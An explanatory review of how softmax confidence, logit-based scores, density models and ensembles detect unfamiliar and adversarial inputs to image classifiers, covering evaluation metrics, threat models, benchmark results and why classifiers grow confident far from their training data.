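# Softmax confidence, model likelihoods and ensemble disagreement as detectors of unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

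## What are unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, and how are detectors scored?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and assigns every input to one of them. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", because those are its only classes. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the label.

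Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem of unfamiliar inputs to a closed-world assumption. Developers train and test a classifier on inputs from a single distribution, but nothing guarantees that the inputs it receives after deployment will come from the same one. Inputs from the training distribution are familiar, or in-distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the study of outliers back to 1969. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier errs. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2004, at first mostly on simpler linear classifiers and from about 2013 on neural networks.

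### From logits to a decision

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the softmax outputs are about 0.95 and 0.05. An airplane image that produces the same logits also gets 0.95 for "cat", because the outputs must sum to one over cats and dogs, with no share for "neither". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. For these reasons, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned against reading a softmax output directly as confidence in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. On random noise, their digit classifier's softmax output for the predicted class averaged 91%.

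A detector scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system releases the classifier's label; otherwise it withholds the label and may pass the input to a person. The system's operator chooses the threshold, and a stricter one catches more bad inputs but also rejects more good ones.

Four families of signal can supply the score:

- Softmax confidence and its relatives measure how strongly the classifier's own outputs favour one of the known classes.
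- A density model, which is a generative model trained on the same kind of data, assigns each input a probability density (its likelihood), and the detector rejects inputs whose likelihood is low.
- An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, and the detector rejects inputs on which their predictions diverge.
- A self-supervised score comes from a task whose answers lie in the input itself, such as working out how far an image has been turned, and the detector takes poor performance on the task as a sign of unfamiliarity.

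### What a detector may have to catch

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. The simplest failure is a misclassified familiar input, where the classifier labels an ape "bear" even though the ape is much like those in the training set.

Suppose the picture shows an ape of a breed missing from the training set, or an ape photographed through fog. The right answer is still "ape", but the input looks different. This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. A semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier never learned, so none of its possible answers is right. A meerkat is a near semantic shift because it is still an animal, and a photograph of a house number is a far one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution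 Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as separate axes. In its driving example, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system trained without bicycles, while night-time driving is a covariate shift that may degrade performance on familiar objects.

Researchers define near and far in more than one way. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, counts a dataset as near if it differs from the training data only in its classes, and as far if its visual style obviously differs too. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes), the near set includes CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten other classes, and the far set includes the handwritten digits of MNIST. Because far datasets differ in both classes and style, a detector may do well on them mostly by responding to the style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022)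 reports experiments indicating that detectors built for semantic shift (new classes) respond mostly to covariate shift (changed appearance), and so tend to reject known classes whose appearance has changed.

Whether that rejection is a mistake depends on the application. Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial, because developers usually want an image classifier to cope with new styles and lighting. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might answer only on inputs that closely match its training data. A later edition of the benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), includes "full-spectrum" tests in which the detector should accept covariate-shifted images of known classes.

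Adversarial examples are formally a kind of covariate shift, since the true label does not change. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, place them closest to the training data of all such shifts, because the change can be too small to see. Unlike in other covariate shifts, somebody chose the change because it causes an error. Random noise of the same size would usually do much less harm.

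### Why one score has to do all this work

The practical argument, which Jaeger and colleagues defend, is that users want to know whether to trust a label and care little why it might be wrong. Any score that separates a classifier's failures from its correct answers is therefore a candidate, whichever research field produced it. Karunanayake and colleagues add that a deployed system may meet both novel and hostile inputs, and that a single mechanism takes less work to run, maintain and explain than two.

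There are good reasons to doubt that one number is enough. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A blurred picture of a cat can be hard to label even when it clearly belongs to the training distribution. If some of the airplane's features happen to be ones that distinguish cats from dogs, there may be little uncertainty about its label but a great deal about whether it belongs.

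A change in training can also help one aim and hurt the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, a method that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at flagging MNIST digits but worse at giving low confidence to its own errors on familiar images. They propose using two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the predicted label is right, and accepting a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold. The second score helped clearly on far inputs but only marginally on near ones, so the proposal only partly resolves the conflict.

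The usual OOD benchmark labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar and scores the detector on how well it reproduces those labels. Jaeger and colleagues object that this rewards a detector for accepting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A high score is evidence that the detector recognises a change of dataset, but only indirect evidence that it catches errors.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the two meanings of "false positive"

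Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

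AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) were among the early users of this measure, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*.

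The term "false positive rate" (FPR) is used in two opposite ways. In FPR95, familiar inputs are the positives, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts as familiar. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows this convention. Papers on adversarial detection often treat adversarial inputs as the positives instead. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), for example, defines the false positive rate as the proportion of clean examples that the detector flags as adversarial. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) reports a worst false positive rate of 0.12%, meaning that 12 clean test images were flagged as adversarial. A reader used to FPR95 could take the same number to mean that almost no attacks went undetected.

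Metrics also vary in work on misclassified inputs. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) finds little consensus in that field and uses AUROC together with the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%, where others use 95%. "False alarm rate" is a safer name for the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly rejects. The FPR95 threshold fixes this share at 5%.

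### What the rates mean in a stream of real inputs

Neither measure reflects how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 60% is run on a million inputs, 1% of which are unfamiliar. It accepts 95% of the familiar inputs and 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Inputs | Accepted | Rejected (alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 990,000 | 940,500 | 49,500 |
| Unfamiliar | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
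| All | 1,000,000 | 946,500 | 53,500 |

The detector raises 53,500 alarms, of which 4,000, or 7.5%, are correct. A person who checks every alarm will find about twelve ordinary inputs for each unfamiliar one, and the detector will still miss 6,000 unfamiliar inputs. If half of the million inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 225,000 alarms, and 89% of them would be correct. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases.

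Plain accuracy does not solve the problem. The detector in the table makes the right decision on 94.5% of inputs, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel reject accuracy for this reason. Alongside AUROC they report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise one. However, benchmarks seldom contain the mix that a deployed system will meet. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses another common summary, "detection error", which weights familiar and unfamiliar inputs as if they were equally frequent. For even half of its alarms to be right in the 1% stream, the detector in the table would have to lower its false alarm rate from 5%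 to about 0.4% while still catching the same 4,000 inputs.

### Threat models

All of these figures are averages over inputs that were not chosen to defeat the detector, whereas an attacker looks for inputs on which it fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary may find it by searching. A claim of security therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows.

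An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). An attacker can also try to fool the detector, by altering an unfamiliar input so that the detector accepts it or a familiar input so that the detector rejects it.

A perturbation budget usually defines what the attacker can do by setting the largest change allowed. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep the distance D(x, x′) at or below a limit ε. Under the L∞ distance, no single pixel may change by more than ε; L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance over all the pixels, and L0 counts how many pixels changed. A small budget is meant to keep the true label the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers observe no such limit, but argue that a defence that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

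White-box access means that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Black-box access means that the attacker cannot see inside the model, though the term often allows a limited number of queries. Security analyses usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs tend not to stay secret. A defence that resists white-box attacks also resists black-box attacks, but one that resists black-box attacks may not resist white-box attacks.

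A static attack targets only the classifier, even if the attacker has all its parameters. A detector-aware attack, which the literature calls adaptive, also aims to get past the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) divide detector-aware attackers into those who have the detector's parameters and those who know only how its designers trained it. The latter can train a substitute and attack that, since adversarial examples often work on more than one model. Carlini and colleagues regard a detector's success against static attacks as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect success against stronger attacks.

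The search usually relies on gradients. The gradient of the classifier's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the input shows, for every pixel at once, which direction of change raises the error and how fast. In projected gradient descent, the most common method, the attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, moves back inside the budget if the step went outside it, and repeats. To evade a detector as well, the attacker includes the detector's score in the quantity being optimised and searches for inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind to evade all ten detectors they studied.

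## How does softmax confidence separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

The cheapest detector uses a number that every softmax classifier already produces. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the K softmax outputs:

MSP(x) = exp(z_max) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_max is the input's largest logit. Using MSP as a detector takes no extra training, no examples of unfamiliar inputs and almost no computation.

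Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline in 2016. They trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech, ran each one on its own test set and on data from another source, and measured how well MSP separated the two. One of the text models was a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
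|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 72% | 95% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

For the tagger, detection gets harder as the unfamiliar text becomes more like the training data. Weblogs are more like the newspaper prose it was trained on than tweets are, and MSP does little better than chance on weblogs.

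The 91% for noise makes no sense as a probability, since the image contains no digit. MSP still separates the same noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and real digits usually scored higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that MSP is a poor measure of confidence but is useful for ranking inputs. They found the same with the digit classifier's mistakes. Its wrong answers had an average MSP of 86%, but MSP separated them from right answers with an AUROC of 97%.

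An operator therefore has to set the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs, as in FPR95, rather than by deciding how sure the system ought to be. Even a threshold of 90% would probably let through much of the noise. It also follows that a new formula improves on MSP only if it ranks inputs differently.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the class probabilities more even but never changes which class has the highest one. With only two classes, it also doesn't change how MSP ranks inputs, because MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

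With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the ranking. Suppose one input has logits (6, 2, 1) and another has logits (6, 3, −6). At T = 1 their MSPs are 0.976 and 0.953, so the first looks more familiar. At T = 10 they are 0.439 and 0.490, so the second looks more familiar. At a low temperature, MSP depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and the second largest, which is wider for the first input. At a high temperature, the gaps between the largest logit and all the others count about equally, and the second input ranks higher because its third logit is so far below its largest.

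ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) builds on this effect. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two versions by how much access to the classifier they need. The simpler one needs only the outputs and rescales them with a temperature, often as high as 1,000. The full version also needs gradients, which it uses to find the small change to each pixel that would raise the softmax output of the predicted class. It makes that change, runs the classifier again and uses the new score. The method relies on the change raising the score more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Attackers use the same kind of gradient step to make classifiers fail.

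The full version requires a gradient computation and a second run for every input, and someone has to choose both the temperature and the size of the change. *OpenOOD v1.5* criticises the work on ODIN and several later methods for choosing such settings on the test data, which makes the results too optimistic. The benchmark supplies separate validation images, and the unfamiliar ones share no classes with the unfamiliar test images.

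### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to all of them leaves every output unchanged, so MSP contains no information about their overall level. Two other scores keep it. The maximum logit is simply z_max. The energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

LSE(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Papers usually define energy as the negative of this quantity, so that low energy means familiar. Here a higher score means more familiar throughout.

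| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1) | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| (3, −1, −2) | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |
| (6, 6, 1) | 0.498 | 6 | 6.70 |

The second input has the same logits as the first, each lowered by 3. Both have the same MSP, but the second is much less familiar according to the other scores. This difference helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they tend to produce weak evidence for every class. The third input matches two classes equally well, as a picture of an animal halfway between a husky and a wolf might. It has the lowest MSP of the three and the highest log-sum-exp.

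The three scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula gives

log MSP(x) = z_max − LSE(x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to explain how the scores differ. All three rise with the largest logit. High logits for the other classes lower MSP, raise the energy score and have no effect on the maximum logit. The energy score can exceed the maximum logit by at most log K, which is about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. With few classes, the two scores therefore often behave almost identically.

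### Why no output score wins everywhere

Shijo and colleagues compared the scores on six networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The figures below are FPR95 averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | **77.8%** | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | **64.3%** |
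| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8% | **55.9%** | 63.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 45.2% | **39.9%** | 40.9% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | **47.9%** | 48.7% |
| Eva | 40.9% | 36.6% | **34.8%** |
| Average | 58.3% | **54.5%** | 56.4% |

Each score performs best in some cases. Sorting each image's logits from largest to smallest and comparing familiar with unfamiliar images at each rank shows why. The largest logit is reliably higher for familiar images, but at lower ranks the direction of the difference varies with the network and even with the rank. On ResNet-50d it works better to count the other logits against familiarity, as MSP does. On MobileNetV3 it works better to count them in favour, as energy does, so no formula that gives them a fixed sign can suit both networks.

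Which score is best also depends on the metric. MSP has the worst average FPR95 of the three but the best average AUROC, at 82.1% against 81.9% for the maximum logit and 80.7% for energy. The choice of network matters more than the choice of score. Switching from ResNet-50d to Eva roughly halves FPR95 with any of the three scores, while switching scores on a given network changes it by at most 11 points.

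Shijo and colleagues' method uses artificial unfamiliar data, made from training images, to choose the useful ranks for each network and the sign for each rank. It lowers the average FPR95 to 47.8%, although plain energy beats it on MobileNetV3.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a simpler observation. Familiar images tend to produce one high logit and low values elsewhere, while unfamiliar images produce a flatter list. Their score, LogitGap, is the average distance from the largest logit to the others:

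LogitGap(x) = ((z_max − z₂′) + … + (z_max − z_K′)) / (K − 1)

where z₂′, …, z_K′ are the remaining logits in descending order. In practice they average over only the top-ranked logits, for example the top 20% of classes, because the least likely classes add mostly noise. LogitGap gives 4.5 for both (6, 2, 1) and (3, −1, −2), so it ignores the overall level just as MSP does. The difference is that distant rivals count in proportion to their distance, whereas at ordinary temperatures MSP hardly registers them.

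The paper proves that LogitGap's error rate is no worse than that of MSP when the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet. At temperatures that high, MSP ranks inputs almost exactly as the full LogitGap does. The theorem is therefore of little use at ordinary temperatures, and the evidence for LogitGap comes from its experimental results.

### Scoring with image-text models

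The same scores carry over to models that connect images with text. CLIP, the best known of these, learned from captioned images to represent pictures and texts as vectors, with a picture close to the texts that describe it. To turn it into a classifier, a user writes a list of class names. The logit for each class is the cosine similarity between the image vector h and the vector t_i of the class name, divided by a temperature τ:

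z_i = cos(h, t_i) / τ

The score is then the largest softmax output. Researchers call this maximum concept matching (MCM) in this setting, though Liang and colleagues point out that the calculation is the same as for MSP.

"Familiar" has a somewhat different meaning here, because CLIP wasn't trained on the user's list of classes. The detector has to decide whether an image belongs to one of those classes. An image that doesn't is unfamiliar, even if CLIP's training data included thousands of similar pictures.

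Softmax still leaves no share for "none of these". Suppose the list contains only "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of an airplane has a similarity of 0.25 to the first and 0.22 to the second. With τ = 0.01 the logits are 25 and 22, and the score is 0.95. But with an image-text model the user can add more names. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, describe a method called NegLabel, which adds a large set of names for things outside the list and computes what share of the total falls on the known classes:

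s(x) = (sum of exp(z) over known classes) / (sum of exp(z) over known classes and added names)

If "airplane" is among the added names and has a similarity of 0.29, the score drops from 0.95 to about 0.02. The method's performance therefore depends on which names are added. NegLabel draws its names from WordNet, a database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the known classes. This tends to leave out close relatives of the known classes, which are what a near input is likely to show. A later method instead uses a language model to suggest plausible outliers.

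Without added names, CLIP's scores detect unfamiliar images poorly when the list of classes is long, because a longer list gives an unfamiliar image more chances to resemble something on it. Liang and colleagues tested one version of CLIP on three collections of unfamiliar images chosen to share no classes with ImageNet. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the list, FPR95 averaged 78.8% for MCM, 77.5% for the maximum logit, 81.6% for energy and 74.9% for a version of LogitGap that automatically chooses how many top-ranked classes to use. With 100 ImageNet classes and the same three collections, it averaged 49.9% for MCM and 44.2% for LogitGap.

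### Current standings on near and far sets

*OpenOOD v1.5* is still a common benchmark. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes comparison figures from the public OpenOOD leaderboard, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses the OpenOOD near and far sets alongside a medical benchmark. The table gives average FPR95 for output-based scores on those sets. Liang and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 figures, and *RankOOD* (2025) reports those for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

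| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 31.7% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | – | – | 54.8% | 34.0% |
| ODIN | 76.2% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| Maximum logit | 61.3% | 41.7% | – | – |
| Energy | 61.3% | 41.7% | – | – |
| LogitGap | 44.5% | 30.1% | – | – |

MSP, the oldest of these scores, still performs well. On CIFAR-10 it accepts far fewer unfamiliar images as familiar than energy or the maximum logit does, although the three scores' AUROCs are within half a percentage point of one another on both near and far datasets. ODIN does best on a few far datasets, such as iNaturalist's nature photographs, but clearly worse than MSP on the near ones.

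Every score in the table does worse on near inputs than on far ones. The benchmark's designers sorted the CIFAR-10 datasets into near and far groups by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its datasets by how badly detectors did on them, which creates some of the gap between near and far on ImageNet.

Special training has only slightly improved detection on the near sets. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) train a network to give artificial in-between inputs a smaller internal representation. Its FPR95 on the near sets is 51.0% for CIFAR-100, against 54.8% for temperature scaling and 55.5% for the maximum logit. For ImageNet-200 it is 53.0%, less than two points better than plain MSP. The best score still depends on the dataset. The length of the network's internal feature vector gives an FPR95 of 31.3% on CIFAR-10, half that of MSP, but 98.8% on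 CIFAR-100, with an AUROC below chance.

These benchmarks may still overstate how well detectors work, because their unfamiliar images come from other collections and can differ from the familiar ones in style. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by searching ImageNet's validation set for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. For example, one picture labelled "electric ray" shows a different fish, a Denison barb. They found 655 such images and tested 21 detectors, including MSP, the maximum logit and energy, on eight classifiers. Even with the best detector for each classifier, FPR95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%. For six of the eight, the best detector measured distances between internal features instead of using the logits. With at least one CLIP-style model, the best of seven output-based scores accepted 87.0% of the unfamiliar images. No combination of model and detector, including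 those with added names, had an FPR95 below 51%.

This test is unusually hard because ImageNet's human checkers had already accepted every image under a wrong label. It is closer to a worst case for non-adversarial inputs than to what a deployed system would normally receive.

### A test on diseased apple leaves

Classifiers in use often have a much narrower task than those in benchmarks. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". It averaged 93.4% accuracy across the five classes. Shah then tested it on images of cars, textures and flowers. Each cell below gives AUROC followed by FPR95.

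| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48% / 100% | 78% / 94% | 42% / 100% |
| Energy, no retraining | 52% / 100% | 78% / 96% | 40% / 100% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 75% / 90% | 84% / 66% | 79% / 75% |
| Energy, with fine-tuning | 94% / 31% | 94% / 23% | 95% / 21% |

MSP was useless on cars and flowers. Its AUROC of 42% on flowers means that the classifier was usually more confident about a flower than about a leaf. Cars are far from leaves by any human standard, yet they were about as hard to detect as flowers. Switching to energy without retraining raised AUROC slightly on cars, barely changed it on textures and lowered it slightly on flowers, while FPR95 stayed above 95% on all three. These figures hardly support Shah's claim that the switch brings a meaningful improvement.

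Two changes to training did help. The first replaced softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs, one per class, so that an input could score low on all of them. This needed no unfamiliar images. The second fine-tuned the classifier on 1,600 general photographs as well as the leaves, penalising a low log-sum-exp on leaves and a high one on the other photographs. Accuracy on the leaves fell by about one percentage point.

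A sixth output for "none of these", trained on the same 1,600 photographs, did even better, with an FPR95 of 0.1% or less on all three sets. Shah treats this as an upper bound because it needs labelled unfamiliar data, but the fine-tuned energy method used the same photographs. Leaves may be easy to tell from general photographs once a network has been trained to do it, so the result might not carry over to tasks with more varied classes.

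Shah also scored each image by how close its internal features in the original network were to those of the training leaves. This score separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%. The paper reports the AUROC for softmax outputs in the same comparison as 58% in the text and 42% in the results table, but the features did far better on either figure.

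## Why are classifiers confident about inputs they have never seen?

Classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar inputs, as the apple-leaf classifier was about flowers, for two reasons. The first is geometric. In many common networks, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves far from the training data. The second is that a classifier learns only to choose between its known classes, and an input can fit one class much better than the others without belonging to any of them.

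### Why confidence grows with distance

In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for almost any input x and any ε > 0, multiplying x by some factor α makes the network's softmax output for one class at least 1 − ε. The theorem covers networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling, so it applies to ordinary image classifiers such as ResNets.

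The proof begins with the shape of the function that the network computes. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region

z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

where the vector v_k holds the pixel weights for class k and a_k is a constant. Both change from one region to the next. A function of this kind is called piecewise affine.

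As α grows, the point αx moves along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, so once αx leaves a region it can never return. There are finitely many regions, so αx eventually stays in one of them.

In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, a straight line in α with slope v_k · x. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that keeps growing, so the softmax output for that class approaches 1. For example, if two classes have logits 0.5α + 1 and 0.3α + 2, they tie at α = 5, and the first class gets 95% at α = 20 and 99.99% at α = 50.

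The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k in any region. If the two leading classes did, their logits would differ by a fixed amount and confidence in neither class would approach 100%. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly conceivable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. "Almost any input" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of producing such a tie.

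Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by T only means that confidence rises at a larger α. With T = 1,000, the first class in the example reaches 95% at an α of about 15,000 instead of 20. The maximum logit and the energy score also fail if the steepest slope is positive, because both then grow without limit along the ray and make the input look more and more familiar.

### From scaled noise to valid images

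Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor by which they could multiply each image to raise a network's confidence to 99.9%. They found one in every trial. The median over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, and a ray may leave the range of valid images long before it reaches its last region. Hein and colleagues therefore clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, which sets every value above 1 to 1. After scaling by 8.1, about seven in eight values end up at 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the training set, still received more than 95% confidence. So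 the problem also occurs with valid images, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Training against adversarial noise reduced the share of these images above 95% confidence to between 0% and 50%, but scaling the noise far enough without clipping it still produced 99.9% confidence.

Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input x and the N training points x₁, …, x_N:

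z_k(x) = c_k1 exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + c_kN exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

Each term is a bump centred on one training point. Far from all of them every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every class's probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

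where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, an input at a distance of 2.64 or more gets between 9% and 11% for every class.

Hein and colleagues left a similar guarantee for neural networks as an open problem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the confidence of some networks already does not approach 100% on far-away inputs. Layer normalisation, which vision transformers use, rescales the internal features of each input separately, and this keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, does not bound them. Even bounded logits can give high confidence, since with two classes a difference of 7 between the logits is enough for 99.9%.

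### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found meaningless images that classifiers label with near certainty. Their evolutionary search changed images at random and kept a changed image if it raised the softmax output of some class above the best so far. In fewer than 50 rounds, the search produced images for each digit that looked like static, yet a digit classifier labelled them as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

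An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.6%, although confidence reached 99% for 45 of them. Searching among patterns with symmetries and repeated shapes raised the median to 88.1% in 5,000 rounds. Following the gradient of the softmax output also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

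Many of the patterns contain a feature that distinguishes the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the confidence, so the extra copies had been raising it even though no real object has them.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images because they learn boundaries between classes, and the region assigned to a class can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. An image deep inside that region can therefore receive high confidence even if it is not near any training image.

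The images do not depend entirely on the quirks of one network. A second ImageNet network, with the same design but different random starting weights, gave about 64% of them the same label, though only 6% received 99% confidence from both networks. When the search used the averaged output of three networks with different designs, it still reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Because all of these images came from a deliberate search, they are evidence that such inputs exist and are easy to find, but not that a deployed system would often meet one by accident.

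### Uncertainty about the label is not uncertainty about the origin

Removing the geometric problem would still leave the classifier with the wrong task. Softmax outputs estimate the probability of each class on the assumption that the input belongs to one of them:

P(class k | input x, x is familiar)

A detector needs a different quantity:

P(x is familiar | input x)

Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and training only on familiar inputs fits the first but doesn't constrain the second. They conclude that the whole approach is misspecified and that a better formula for the score can't fix it. They extend the objection to ensembles and density models.

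In a small demonstration, a network trained on CIFAR-10's cars and trucks was tested on dogs. It labelled the dogs "truck", and its confidence had the same distribution as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. This happened even though dogs look nothing like trucks, because the network had only had to learn what separates trucks from cars.

A detector that relies on label uncertainty will therefore wrongly reject familiar inputs whose label is unclear and accept unfamiliar ones whose label seems clear.

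Li and colleagues tested for the first mistake with ImageNet photographs in which human annotators had identified objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images, although both come from the same distribution. Output-based scores separated the multi-object photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

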